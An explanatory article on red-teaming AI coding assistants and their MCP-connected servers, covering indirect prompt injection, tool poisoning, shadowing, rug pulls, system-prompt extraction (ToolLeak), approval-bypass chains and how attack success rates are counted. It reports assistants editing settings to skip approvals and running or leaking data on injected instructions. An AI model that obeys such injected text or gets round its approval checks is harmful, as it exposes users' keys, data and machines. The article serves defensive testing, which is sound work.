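# Red-teaming an AI coding assistant end to end, including the tools and servers it connects to

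## What is an AI coding assistant connected to, and what does a red team look for?

An AI coding assistant is software in which a language model reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and calls outside services for a programmer. Examples include Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code. A red team is a group that attacks such a product with its owner's permission, to find harmful failures before real attackers do. An attacker who misleads a coding assistant can do more harm than one who gets a chatbot to produce bad text, because the assistant can delete records, publish a password or put a flaw into software that customers will later install.

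The product has two main parts, the model and the harness. The model reads text and proposes the next action. The harness is the program around the model that assembles this text, carries out the proposed actions and enforces permissions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* makes the same distinction, using "agentic harness" for the layer that supplies the tools and manages the model's input. "Coding assistant" means the whole product, including the built-in tools, the settings and the connections to other services.

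### An example company

A hypothetical company has forty developers who make booking software for hotels. They run a coding assistant on their laptops. Another copy runs unattended on the build server, which compiles and tests each proposed code change (a practice called continuous integration). The assistant can reach five services from either place.

| Service | What the assistant does there | Private material it holds | Outsiders who can put text into it |
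|---|---|---|---|
| Code host | Reads code, proposes changes, comments on issues | Private repositories | Anyone, through issues on the company's public repositories |
| Error tracker | Looks up crashes | Technical traces, customer identifiers | Any hotel guest whose typing ends up in an error report |
| Database | Queries records to reproduce a bug | Bookings and contact details | Hotels and guests, in the fields they fill in |
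| Documentation search | Finds manuals for software libraries | Little beyond the search terms | Authors of the web pages in the index |
| Team chat | Reads discussions, posts updates | Internal conversation | Guests in shared channels |

The last column lists entry channels, the routes by which text or code that an attacker controls can reach the assistant. None of them requires a break-in. For example, if a hotel guest types something odd into a booking form and it causes a crash, the error tracker records what the guest typed because the company's developers need to see what caused the crash.

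### One request, from prompt to repair

When a developer types "fix the newest bug", the harness includes that sentence in a longer prompt for the model. In Claude Code, the prompt also contains system instructions, the project's standing instructions, notes saved from earlier sessions and the names of the available tools. The developer may never look at these other parts.

The model then proposes a tool call, which is structured text containing the name of a tool and the values to give it. Here, it is a request to the error tracker for the latest crash. The model can't run anything itself. Before acting on the proposal, the harness checks the permission mode, the setting that decides which actions run automatically, which go to an automated classifier and which need a person's approval. Claude Code users can cycle through four modes. In manual mode, the assistant asks before file edits and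 shell commands. A second mode lets it edit files and run common file commands without asking, and a third restricts it to exploring and planning. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it judges risky. According to Anthropic, auto has been the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions since version 2.1.283, so a developer who keeps the defaults will personally approve few actions.

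If the check allows the call, the harness carries it out and adds the result, called the tool response, to the conversation. The model reads the error report and proposes the next step. Anthropic describes the cycle as evaluating the prompt, calling tools, receiving results and repeating until the task is complete. For a bug, the later rounds might search for the relevant source file, read it, edit it and run the tests again. One short request can set off dozens of actions, and each tool response influences the next action, so text that arrives in the second round can steer everything the assistant does after that.

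Some of these steps are easier to reverse than others. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, and the developer can restore that copy. It has no comparable way to undo other actions, such as deleting a database record or posting a message in the team chat. For those, Anthropic points users to permission modes and permission rules.

The build server runs the same loop, but an event, such as a newly proposed code change, can start the run in place of a developer. No one is present to answer an approval prompt, so whoever configured the run made the permission decisions in advance. If strangers can propose changes to a public repository, they can also control when the assistant starts work and what it reads first.

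### Files, settings and add-ons

Several parts of the product influence the assistant without appearing in the developer's request. Project instruction files are the clearest example. Claude Code reads a text file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and can instead read AGENTS.md, a similar file written for other coding agents. Teams use these files to record conventions ("run the tests before committing"). The file is usually stored in the repository with the code, so anyone who can get a change accepted there can also change the assistant's standing instructions.

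Settings differ from instructions because the harness enforces them regardless of what the model outputs. A settings file can list commands that run without approval. Some settings are organisation-wide policy, others are one person's preferences, and some are stored in the project directory. A developer who opens a stranger's project may therefore receive instructions and configuration along with the code, which is why some products first prompt the developer to confirm that they trust the folder.

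Anthropic lists skills, hooks, subagents and plugins among the ways to extend Claude Code. A skill is a set of instructions that the harness loads when a task needs it. A hook runs automatically at a fixed point in the workflow. A subagent is a helper that works in a separate conversation and returns a summary. A plugin packages several extensions so they can be installed together. It is useful for a red team to know who wrote each extension and who can update it.

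Claude Code saves notes on what it has learned about a developer's preferences and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever comes first, into each new session. An attacker who altered these notes could influence work that begins days later, after the original hostile text is gone.

In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan write that an attacker could feed instructions to an assistant through instruction files (which they call rules files), code dependencies and connected servers. They also stress that developers usually hold elevated rights, so a compromised assistant could move from a laptop towards production systems. They argue from how the products are built and report no trials or measured rates, so a red team can use their work to decide where to look but not to estimate how often an attack would succeed.

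### How the Model Context Protocol connects the services

The assistant in the example connects to its five services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Before MCP, developers often had to write a separate connector for each pair of product and service. The US National Security Agency (NSA) now regards MCP as the de facto standard for these connections, but the agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) adds that adoption has moved faster than the protocol's security model.

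The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation describes three participants. The host is the AI application, in this case the coding assistant. The server is a program that offers tools and data. The client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server, so a host connected to five servers has five clients.

When the assistant connects, the client requests a list of tools from the server. Each entry has a name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema that formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The host merges the entries from all servers into one registry for the model. By default, Claude Code first loads only the tool names and each server's general instructions, then fetches a tool's full definition when the model needs that tool. When the model proposes a call, the host routes it to the right server and returns the response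 to the model. If a server's tool list changes during a session, the server can notify clients that have requested such notices, and those clients then typically request the new list.

Two of these messages, the tool description and the tool response, contain prose that the server's author or its data sources control, and the model reads both. The tool description arrives before the developer has asked for anything. A malicious server can abuse either message, and even an honest server with no fault in its code can pass on a hostile response. The error tracker would do this if a hotel guest had typed instructions into a form.

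The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation limits the standard to the exchange of context and leaves the host application to decide what to do with this text and how to use the language model. The harness is therefore responsible for checking tool calls. Two products that connect to the same server may protect their users quite differently, so a red team cannot assume that a result for one applies to the other.

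Servers also differ in where they run. In the example company, the code host, error tracker, documentation search and team chat offer remote servers, which run on the provider's machines and typically serve many clients over the internet. The database server is local, so the harness starts it as an ordinary program on the laptop and exchanges messages with it directly on that machine.

A local server runs on the developer's own machine, although the word "server" can suggest a remote one. An operating system normally gives a program the rights of the user account that starts it. The developer starts the harness and the harness starts the local server, so the server has the developer's rights. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* asks client makers to warn users that servers run with "the same privileges as the client". Unless something else confines it, the database server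 can open the developer's source code, access keys and personal files, even if none of its advertised tools deals with files. The permission check does little to prevent this, because it covers the calls that the model proposes and not what the server's own code does once it is running.

The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends that clients run local servers in a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit the files and networks a process can reach. The guidance uses "should" for sandboxing and reserves "must" for a narrower requirement, that a client offering one-click installation of local servers show the exact command and get the user's approval first. A red team should therefore check whether a given product sandboxes its local servers.

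A remote server cannot browse the laptop in this way, but it receives whatever the assistant sends it and often acts through the developer's account with the service. The account's permissions can matter more than where the server runs.

### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the assistant will read, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker never talks to the assistant. In the example, a hotel guest enters text that crashes a booking form. The error tracker stores the text, and the assistant reads it hours later when a developer asks it to fix the newest bug.

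The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. Programmers can have database software keep commands separate from the values that fill them, so that a customer's surname never runs as a command. A model has no equally firm boundary. Developers train models to give the user's words more weight than a tool response, and harnesses can label outside content, but these measures only make the attack less likely to succeed and don't rule it out. The assistant also can't ignore everything in an error report, because it needs some of that content to fix the bug.

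How much damage an attack does depends on what else the assistant can reach. An attacker can steal data when the assistant has access to private data, reads hostile content, and has a way to send data out. The hostile content contains instructions to send the private data to the attacker. Removing any one of these conditions prevents this kind of theft. For example, an assistant with no way to send data out may still be misled by a hostile error report, but it won't leak private data.

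The conditions can come from different services. The error tracker might bring in the instruction, the database might hold the guests' contact details, and a comment on a public issue might expose those details. Each connection looks reasonable when its owner reviews it alone, but the assistant's conversation links servers that have no direct connection to one another. Outbound routes are also easy to overlook. For example, a search query to the documentation service leaves the company, and an attacker who can read the service's logs can read the query.

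Sometimes one connection meets all three conditions. The NSA describes a case involving the MCP server for GitHub, a widely used code host. Users gave the tools blanket access to act for them across private and public repositories, so malicious or compromised tools could copy sensitive content from the private repositories into the public ones without the users' knowledge. Hostile text can also arrive through the same connection, because strangers can write issues on a public repository. Narrower access rights would have limited the damage even if the model had been thoroughly misled.

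The red team still has work to do after the combination is broken, because theft is only one kind of harm. Gumbley and Ryan also list running arbitrary system commands, changing critical configuration or source files, and introducing compromised dependencies. An attacker who can't send data out could still destroy records, or plant a flaw in the booking software and wait for the company to ship it.

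### Red-team exercise, benchmark and penetration test

People use these terms loosely, and one project may combine all three activities. They nevertheless answer different questions.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed method of scoring. It allows a fair comparison between two products, or two versions of the same product, because both face the same attacks. But because the set is fixed, the attacks do not change when a defence stops them, and a developer can tune a product to a published set.

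A conventional penetration test looks for exploitable weaknesses in software, networks and their configuration, such as a service that accepts requests without a password or an account with excessive rights. The tester can usually reproduce such a weakness, and an engineer can then fix it and confirm the fix. Much of a coding assistant is ordinary software that testers can examine in the same way. The approach is less suited to the language model, because the same hostile text may fail four times and succeed on the fifth.

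A red team starts with an attacker and a harm, such as "a stranger obtains guests' contact details," and tries any route the rules allow. It acts as an adaptive attacker, revising its attack after seeing how the target responds. It may combine a software flaw with an injected instruction and an approval given without careful review. To test a coding assistant, the team needs a penetration tester's knowledge of permissions and processes. It also needs to repeat its attacks and count the results, as in a benchmark.

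A realistic test environment matters in all three cases. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, which makes testing before release less reliable. An assistant may behave differently in an obviously artificial repository with a file named "secret" than in the company's real one.

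### Counting successes

Red teams organise their attempts by scenario, a test case that combines a user task, an environment, an entry channel and a harm the team tries to cause. Suppose the team at the example company prepares four scenarios, all with the task "fix the newest bug", and makes five attempts at each.

| Entry channel | Harm | Successes in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation page | Assistant adds an unsafe dependency | 0 |
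| Message from a chat guest | Assistant posts internal discussion publicly | 0 |
| Error report | Assistant copies guests' details into a public issue | 1 |
| Issue on a public repository | Assistant publishes private code | 3 |

The attempt-level success rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, which here is 4 out of 20, or 20%. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios with at least one success, which is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Both figures are correct, so if a developer reports only an "attack success rate", readers can't tell which one it is.

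The scenario-level rate also depends on how often the team tried. With a single attempt per scenario, the error-report attack would probably have gone unnoticed. The within-k-attempts rate makes this explicit by giving the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts at a scenario, averaged over the scenarios. If a scenario had c successes in n attempts, the estimate for that scenario is

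1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. For k = 2, the error report gives 1 − 6/10 = 40% and the public issue gives 1 − 1/10 = 90%. The other two scenarios give zero, so the average is 32.5%. With k = 1 the formula returns the attempt-level rate of 20%, and with k = 5 the scenario-level rate of 50%.

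The observed chance of success within five attempts is 50%, because the successes cluster in two scenarios while the other two had none. Treating every attempt as an independent draw at the overall 20% rate would overstate it at 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A useful report gives the count for each scenario next to the total, because the average doesn't show where the attacks succeeded.

The right value of k depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. A guest in the team chat may get one before somebody notices, while a stranger who can keep submitting booking forms, or trigger a run on the build server with every proposed change, may get hundreds. The formula also treats attempts as interchangeable, which suits a team that repeats the same attack. But an adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so the fifth attempt may be much more dangerous than the first.

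## Why does testing the model alone miss risks?

The success rates in the hotel company's exercise came from attacks on a working product, but a tester can also attack the model by itself. In a model-only test, a script sends the model a prompt containing hostile text, often with imitation tools that return prepared answers, and then scores what the model writes. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines models as algorithms and statistical models trained on data to make predictions or decisions, and a system as one or more models combined with data inputs, hardware, software and interfaces. A coding assistant is a system by this definition, and it can fail in at least five ways that a model-only test does not detect.

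### Code that runs before the model is consulted

Before the model reads anything, the harness loads the project's settings and, if they list a local MCP server, runs the stored command that starts it. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a KAIST study of eight coding assistants, found that one product kept these start-up commands in a file inside the project folder and let the assistant overwrite that file freely. An attacker who got one edit into the file could therefore have a command of their choice run the next time the server started.

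The trust prompt may offer little protection against a stranger's project that already contains such a file. The security firm Adversa.AI found that Claude Code's dialogue offered "trust" as the default answer, Digital Today reported in May 2026.

Criminals have also used project files this way. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its GitHub repositories after hackers pushed malware into them. According to one group of researchers, the malware would collect people's credentials when they opened the code in a tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. If opening a project is enough to start the malware, it doesn't matter how well the model resists hostile text.

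A model-only test would miss this because the damage happens before any prompt reaches the model. A tester who pasted the same project files into a prompt might even record that the model correctly refused.

### Reasonable action on false information

In June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht of 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI products, tested whether an attacker who controlled only a public repository could run commands on the computer of anyone who opened it with Claude Code. They took over a developer's machine through a repository that held no malicious code (*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, 2026).

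The attack had three ordinary-looking parts. The repository's setup notes told new users to install a software package and initialise it. The package would not work until it was initialised, and its error message gave the command to run. That command started a setup script, which looked up a configuration value in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory, where domain owners can also store short pieces of text. The script then ran the value as a command.

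The developer asked Claude Code only to get the project running. Claude Code installed the package, hit the error and ran the suggested command. The text returned by the DNS opened a connection to the attacker's server. This gave the attacker an interactive session with the developer's permissions and access to every key and password in that environment. The developer's screen showed two routine lines about initialisation.

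It was wrong to assume that a command's text shows what the command will do. Claude Code could see the error message and the documented fix, but the hostile instruction was in a DNS record that it never read.

A reviewer or a scanner could object to a script that fetches text from the internet and executes it, because that is suspicious whatever the text turns out to be. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far when they claim that no scanner would ever catch this attack, although nobody could have found the hostile command by reading the repository. They describe one successful attack chain and don't give the number of attempts, the model or the permission mode. The permission mode matters because an assistant in manual mode would have asked before running the setup command, although a developer who saw only that command might well have approved it.

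Neither Hall and Engelbrecht nor SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* includes a reply from Anthropic. 0DIN advises toolmakers to show the developer what a command will actually execute, including anything a script fetches while it runs. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* also reports this advice.

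A model-only test would probably record a pass, because the transcript would show the model reading the notes, meeting an error and following the documented fix, as human programmers do every day. A scorer who marked this as a failure would have to fail many correct repairs too. The model's habits still matter somewhat, since a more cautious model might have opened the script before running it. Connected services create the same risk. VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* describes how false error reports can mislead an assistant.

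### Harmless steps that combine into an attack

The KAIST study shows how separate weaknesses combine. Lee and colleagues studied four assistants that run as VS Code extensions and four that come with their own editor or application. They didn't name the assistants because the vendors were still dealing with the team's reports.

For each product, the researchers first listed the ways an outsider's text could reach the assistant. They then used a relay to record the messages between the assistant and its model, and triggered the tools with prompts from two published benchmarks, AgentDojo and RedCode, plus some of their own. Five products had public source code. The researchers reverse-engineered what they could of the others and relied on observation where part of the program ran on the vendor's servers.

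The paper reports 15 security issues. By chaining weaknesses, an attacker could run any command in five of the eight assistants and steal files from anywhere on the machine in four. These attacks worked in the default settings and never triggered an approval prompt. The paper describes three of the chains in detail.

| Entry channel | What the assistant did | Why nothing stopped it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
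| Web page | Rewrote a settings file, then ran a command | The project folder held the switch for approvals, and the assistant could edit it | Attacker's command ran |
| File name inside a third-party module | Read the name in a folder listing, then marked its own command as needing no approval | The harness let the model's output decide whether to ask the user | Attacker's command ran |
| Issue on a code host | Read a key outside the project, then drew a diagram | Neither step needed approval, and the diagram loaded an image from the attacker's server | Key left the machine in the image's address |

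The diagram attack is the clearest example of harmless features combining to create a risk. Developers want an assistant that can read configuration files, and many like one that can draw diagrams. The theft required both abilities and a drawing component that fetched images from the internet without the user's approval.

A model-only test might show that the model obeyed the hostile issue, which would be a useful warning. It would not show that a key had leaked, because with imitation tools the output is only the text of a diagram, and whether that text causes a network request depends on the drawing component. If the tester had checked file reading and diagram drawing separately, both would have passed.

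None of the 15 entries on the list is a flaw in a model's training. The largest group, with five entries, involves harnesses that parse compound commands incorrectly and so let a forbidden command through alongside a permitted one. The rest involve approvals, file access, tool calls, a list of permitted commands and the diagram component.

Vendors fixed two of the 15 issues and assigned them numbers in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. The paper's table marks three issues as duplicates of earlier reports, but its text counts only two. The table lists the other ten only as reported. The 15 do not include other findings that vendors dismissed as intended behaviour. Lee and colleagues say vendors dismissed these largely because their security rules did not cover attacks that begin with a user action, such as fetching a web page. The researchers respond that searching the web and copying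 a repository are normal parts of the job.

These figures count the products in which an attack was possible, not how often each attack would succeed. The products may also have changed in the year since September 2025.

### Safeguards that fail or interfere with one another

A product may have several safeguards and still lack a check that everyone assumes is there. When a model proposes a tool call, either the model provider's interface or the harness can verify that the tool is on the permitted list. Lee and colleagues found that Anthropic's interface did not check this, while those for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did. No standard assigned the check to either side, so a harness whose developer relied on the provider could run a tool that the user had switched off.

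Two of the eight assistants would run disabled tools. One of them used its own format for tool calls and never validated the calls, so an attacker's text could make it create a file even in read-only mode.

Extensions can also weaken a safeguard that works in the main product. One assistant let each extension control whether its tools needed approval. Seven of the ten most-installed extensions that offered tools did not ask for approval. One of the seven was Microsoft's Web Search extension, even though the assistant's built-in tool for fetching web pages always asked first.

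Willison's *The Summer of Johann* collects similar failures from August 2025. Claude Code ran a small set of commands without asking for approval, including several network lookup commands that could leak private data inside the names they looked up. Injected text could make GitHub Copilot turn on automatic approval by editing a settings file, a flaw now listed as CVE-2025-53773. In both cases the approval system was working as its developers had built it.

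Testing only the model shows which actions it proposes, but not whether the product's controls would block them. The test can therefore understate or overstate the risk. A model that rarely follows hostile instructions can still cause harm if the product carries out its actions without checks, while a sandbox may prevent nearly all the harm from a model that follows them more often.

### Parts that change after the test

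The attacker in the 0DIN demonstration could replace the hostile command at any time by editing one DNS record. The repository would stay the same, so a team that had inspected it and found the record harmless would see no sign of the new command there. Even without an attacker, an MCP server can revise its list of tools mid-session, and a harness update can alter the default permission mode.

If the product changes but the model stays the same, repeating a model-only test should give about the same score as before. The score would still be accurate for the model, but a reader could easily take it as evidence about the product, which now behaves differently.

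End-to-end tests also go out of date, probably sooner than tests of the model alone, because they depend on more parts. In their comparison of the kinds of access developers can give red teamers, Ahmad and colleagues note that results from an early version may be obsolete by the time the system is finished. Only the released product fully represents the protections in force, but findings from testing it arrive after users already have access.

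### The case for testing whole systems

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of the older practice of red teaming computer networks. Real attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI. A team that attacks only the model, or only the conventional software, is therefore not imitating a real attacker.

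They support this with figures from an earlier review of published work. In 99 papers on AI red teaming, every team attacked an AI component, but none reported scanning the surrounding system, analysing it for vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software. In 69 papers on conventional red teaming, no team attacked an AI component. These figures cover only published research, and companies may do broader work in private. Still, the figures suggest that AI and conventional red teams had left the boundary between model and software largely unexamined, which several of the KAIST attacks crossed.

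Sinha and colleagues also draw on the security engineering principle that individually safe components can interact to produce an unsafe system, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components by putting the right controls around them. Testers therefore cannot determine whether a product is safe from its model's score alone, even when the score is bad.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) distinguishes micro-level red teaming, which attacks the model, from macro-level red teaming, which examines the system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. According to the paper, red teaming began as a way to question plans, and AI companies have narrowed it to looking for faults in things they have already built. At the hotel software company, a macro-level team would have asked, before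 anyone connected the services, why an assistant that reads guests' error reports also needs the bookings database. Asking this at the design stage takes little effort, and acting on the answer could remove a whole class of attack.

Their definition of the system also includes managers, incentives and regulation, whereas OpenAI's covers only hardware, software and interfaces. The narrower definition is enough to cover the failures described above. A tester who uses the wider one will learn more about why a company accepted a risk, but may find it much harder to say when the test is finished.

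Some people want to keep AI red teaming separate from cybersecurity. Sinha and colleagues report that these people see AI as different in kind from other software and think cybersecurity habits would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Supporters propose separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for finding them. This disagreement is mainly about who should do the work and under what rules. Cost is a stronger objection to system testing.

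### The case for testing the model

Model tests are easy to repeat. A tester can send the same thousand hostile prompts to two models overnight and compare the results without rebuilding repositories or resetting accounts. Ahmad and colleagues note that direct access to a model's programming interface makes automated testing possible, while the consumer product comes closest to the way people use the system. A company choosing between two models needs this kind of controlled comparison, because if it tested two complete products, a difference in the results could come from the models, the permission settings or many other causes.

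An improvement in the model also reaches every product built on it. All three of the detailed KAIST attacks began with text that the model should have ignored. A model that reliably ignored it would have stopped all three, even without repairs to the harnesses. Without such a model, each harness's developers would have had to find and fix their own faults, which small teams may never do. Developers report that newer models do resist injected instructions better.

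It is also impractical to test every configuration. In the example company, five services that can each be connected or disconnected give 32 combinations. Four permission modes and two places to run the assistant raise the total to 256. Testing four scenarios five times each in every configuration would take 5,120 runs, and a new version of the harness would require repeating them. Some combinations are impractical, but other customers will have services and add-ons the vendor has never heard of. The company that trains the model often does not control the harness, so a model test may be the only test it can run for all its customers.

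These are good reasons to keep model tests, and cost limits what anyone can reasonably demand of a system test, but the gaps remain. A more robust model can't stop a command that runs before the model starts, and it may help only a little when the false information looks ordinary. Persistent attackers can also overcome a low failure rate. If a model obeys a hostile error report once in a hundred attempts, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success, and what happens next depends on the harness.

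Because there are so many possible configurations, a vendor should choose carefully which ones to test. It can test the default settings and the connections that could do the most damage, and state what it left out.

### What each kind of test can establish

Testing a model alone can measure how often one version of it obeys a given set of hostile texts and how that rate compares with another model's, but it can't establish whether a product built on the model is safe. An end-to-end test can establish that an attacker's input led to a real effect, such as a stolen key, in one configuration on one date. A single success proves that the attack is possible. The result doesn't necessarily apply to another company's settings, and it may not show which part was at fault unless the testers kept detailed logs.

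Teams can learn something about both the model and the product from the same exercise by recording the model's proposals separately from their effects. Suppose a team makes 100 attempts, the model proposes the harmful action in 30 of them, and the approval check or the sandbox stops 28. The model's failure rate is 30% and the product's is 2%. A developer who publishes only the 2% conceals how heavily the product relies on two safeguards, and a faulty update to either could push the figure much closer to 30%. If harm occurs although the model proposed nothing that looked harmful, the team should use the logs to check what the harness ran on its own and what the model's ordinary-looking commands did.

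## How can a connected server mislead or attack the assistant?

When a red team uses its logs to trace a failure to a connected server, it has to work out what the attacker controlled, because that determines how to reproduce the attack and who can fix it. A hostile server is one its author built to attack users. An exploitable server has an honest author but a flaw in its code that an attacker can reach through the assistant. A carrying server works as its author intended but passes on text that an outsider wrote.

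A server's role can change. The hotel company's error tracker carries text typed by guests every day. A carelessly written new search function could make it exploitable, and an attacker who took over the provider's release process could make it hostile, so it makes sense to assign a role for each scenario rather than one for the server.

| Role | What the attacker controls | What the tester should control | Mistake that spoils the test |
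|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Everything the server sends and everything its code does | A purpose-built server with a useful function, installed as a developer would install it | The server has no believable function, so the model has no reason to call it |
| Exploitable | Some of the text that ends up in a tool call | A copy of the real server at the flawed version, with a log of its file, command and network activity | An imitation server returns a prepared answer, so the flawed code never runs |
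| Carrying | The fields that outsiders can fill in | Those fields only, on a test account with the unmodified service | The tester writes the whole tool response, including parts no outsider could change |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make. A guest can influence the message in a crash report but not the tracker's own labels and headings. A tester who forges the entire response gives the simulated guest more control than a real one has, so the measured success rate may be too high.

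### What the model reads from a server

A server's text reaches the model in tool descriptions, argument schemas and tool responses. An argument schema usually includes a sentence explaining each input. An attacker can hide instructions in those sentences as easily as in the tool description, so a reviewer who reads only the tool description may miss them.

A hostile server can attack through any text it sends the model, including tool descriptions, schemas and responses. It can also do harm in its own code, which the model never sees. An exploitable server has accurate descriptions and schemas, but an attack can reach it through the values the model puts into a tool call. A carrying server delivers the attacker's words to the model in a tool response.

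In some products, a server can also attack the assistant through sampling, an MCP feature that lets the server ask the client to run a prompt through the model. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, point out that the specification allows the server to write this prompt in the user's role and doesn't require the host to show where it came from. A tester should check whether the product supports sampling and, if it does, what the developer sees when a server sends a prompt.

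### Hostile servers and tool poisoning

In tool poisoning, a server's author hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. Suppose a developer at the hotel company installs a currency converter from a public marketplace. The converter works, but its description also states that every conversion requires the contents of a private settings file. When the developer asks for a price in euros, the model reads the file and sends its contents to the converter.

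Inspecting the converter before installation may not be enough. In a shadowing attack, one tool's description changes how the model uses a different, legitimate tool, so the tool that does the damage looks harmless. In a rug pull, the server behaves properly until people have approved it, then changes.

In *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested hostile servers one component at a time. They listed the paths by which hostile content could pass through a server's components and the model to cause a harmful action. Security experts then built a server for each combination of 19 paths and six goals, 114 servers in all. The goals were data theft, remote control of the machine, downloading and running a program, ransomware, sabotage and a backdoor for later access. Every server also had a real function, such as booking flights.

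The evaluators typed an ordinary request, then left the assistant to work alone. They tested Cursor with five models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, Gemini 3.0, DeepSeek 3.1 and GPT-5) and Anthropic's Claude Desktop application with the two Claude models. They tested each server five times with each combination of application and model, so every published rate for a path is based on 30 attempts. The table shows the average of the five Cursor results for six of the paths. "Built-in tool" means one of the harness's own tools, such as its command runner.

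| Where the author put the hostile material | Where the harmful action took place | Average success on Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Built-in tool | 53% |
| Tool response | Built-in tool | 39% |
| Description of one tool and response of another | Built-in tool | 39% |
| Description of one tool and code of another | Server's own code | 86% |
| Response of one tool and code of another | Server's own code | 94% |
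| Code alone | Server's own code | 100% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that attacks spread over several components succeed more often because no single component looks malicious. In the description-and-code servers, for example, the hidden instruction is only to add a file path to an argument. The harm happens later, when the server's code detects the path and acts on it. A model that would refuse to send a password file to a stranger may still add the path because doing so looks harmless.

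On average, combining a description with a response did no better than using a response alone when the harm still had to go through a built-in tool. Attacks succeeded more often when the harmful action was in the server's code, which neither the model nor the harness examined. Code alone succeeded every time, in both applications and with every model, because the user's ordinary request was enough to run it. A hostile start-up command in the server's configuration also worked every time.

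An attacker might still prefer a split attack. A local server's code can usually read the developer's files directly, but a remote server's code runs on another machine and relies on the model to send it the data. A split attack can also get past a scanner that examines each component separately.

Results varied widely between models. GPT-5 called a built-in tool as instructed in 40% of attempts when the hostile instruction was in a tool description, but in only 3.3% when it was in a tool response. Huang and colleagues suggest that models find descriptions harder to distrust because they need them to learn what a tool does, whereas a response is plainly outside data. Four of the five models followed instructions in descriptions more often than those in responses, two of them by small margins, while DeepSeek 3.1 went slightly the other way. Moving the instruction within the introductory text,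 from the description to the argument schema, changed the result by at most two attempts in 30.

The application running the model also affected the results. In Claude Desktop, none of the text-only attacks on built-in tools succeeded. Huang and colleagues credit the application's defences, though Claude Desktop and Cursor may also give the model different built-in tools. The effect of a newer model depended on the application. In Cursor, attacks that combined a response with server code succeeded 100% of the time against Sonnet 4.0 and 96.7% against Sonnet 4.5. In Claude Desktop, they succeeded 13.3% of the time against Sonnet 4.0 and 70% against Sonnet 4.5. The paper's text gives a range of 66.7% to 100% for split attacks of this kind, but its own table includes the 13.3% rate.

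Adding steps helped the attacker only up to a point. When Huang and colleagues added another tool call and round of model reasoning to three of the paths, successful attacks on Cursor fell from 103 to 87 out of 150 attempts. Each extra round gives the model another chance to notice the attack or do something else.

These rates all assume that the developer has already installed a hostile server, which may be uncommon. Huang and colleagues also built a detector that runs a server in a simulated host and compares the server's behaviour with its advertised function. Using it, they found two malicious servers among 1,672 from marketplaces. The true number could be higher, because the sample included only servers that ran without extra configuration and the detector had missed about 9% of the malicious servers in an earlier trial. A red team should report the chance of installation separately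 from the chance of success afterwards.

### Learning the assistant's instructions first

A hostile server can also extract the assistant's system prompt, which contains the product developer's standing instructions to the model. In a red-team exercise on six coding products (Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae), researchers did this with a malicious tool and named the weakness ToolLeak. The tool requests an argument that looks harmless, the model fills it with text from its own instructions, and the tool call sends that text to the server.

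The leak worked on 19 of 25 product-model pairings, including every product running a Claude or Grok model. A system prompt is rarely a valuable secret in itself, but it can reveal the safety rules the product gives the model and how they are worded. The researchers used this information to write a second attack, split between the tool's description and its response. That attack ran code of their choice on every pairing they tested.

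Combining the description and the response was the most successful method here, although it gained nothing in the servers that Huang and colleagues built. This may be because Huang and colleagues wrote each attack to work on any application and model, while the ToolLeak researchers adapted theirs to what they had just learned. A team that tests only generic hostile servers could therefore underestimate an attacker who has time to study the product. These counts of pairings, like the KAIST study's counts of products, are not success rates.

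### Honest servers with exploitable flaws

In a taint-style flaw, untrusted ("tainted") input reaches a dangerous operation without an adequate check. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 53 reported flaws in 45 MCP servers and classed 43 of them as taint-style. The most common type was command injection (27 cases), in which input becomes part of a system command. Another nine flaws let a file path lead outside the permitted folder.

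One of their examples is Markdownify, a server that converts web pages into Markdown text. It accepted almost any web address, so an attacker could make it fetch pages from the private network around the server. The maintainer added a check that rejected private addresses, but a user soon pointed out that people could bypass it. The tool's description covered only converting a web page, so it gave the model no warning of the danger. Only 7% of the 1,856 tool descriptions that Shi and colleagues examined contained any security guidance.

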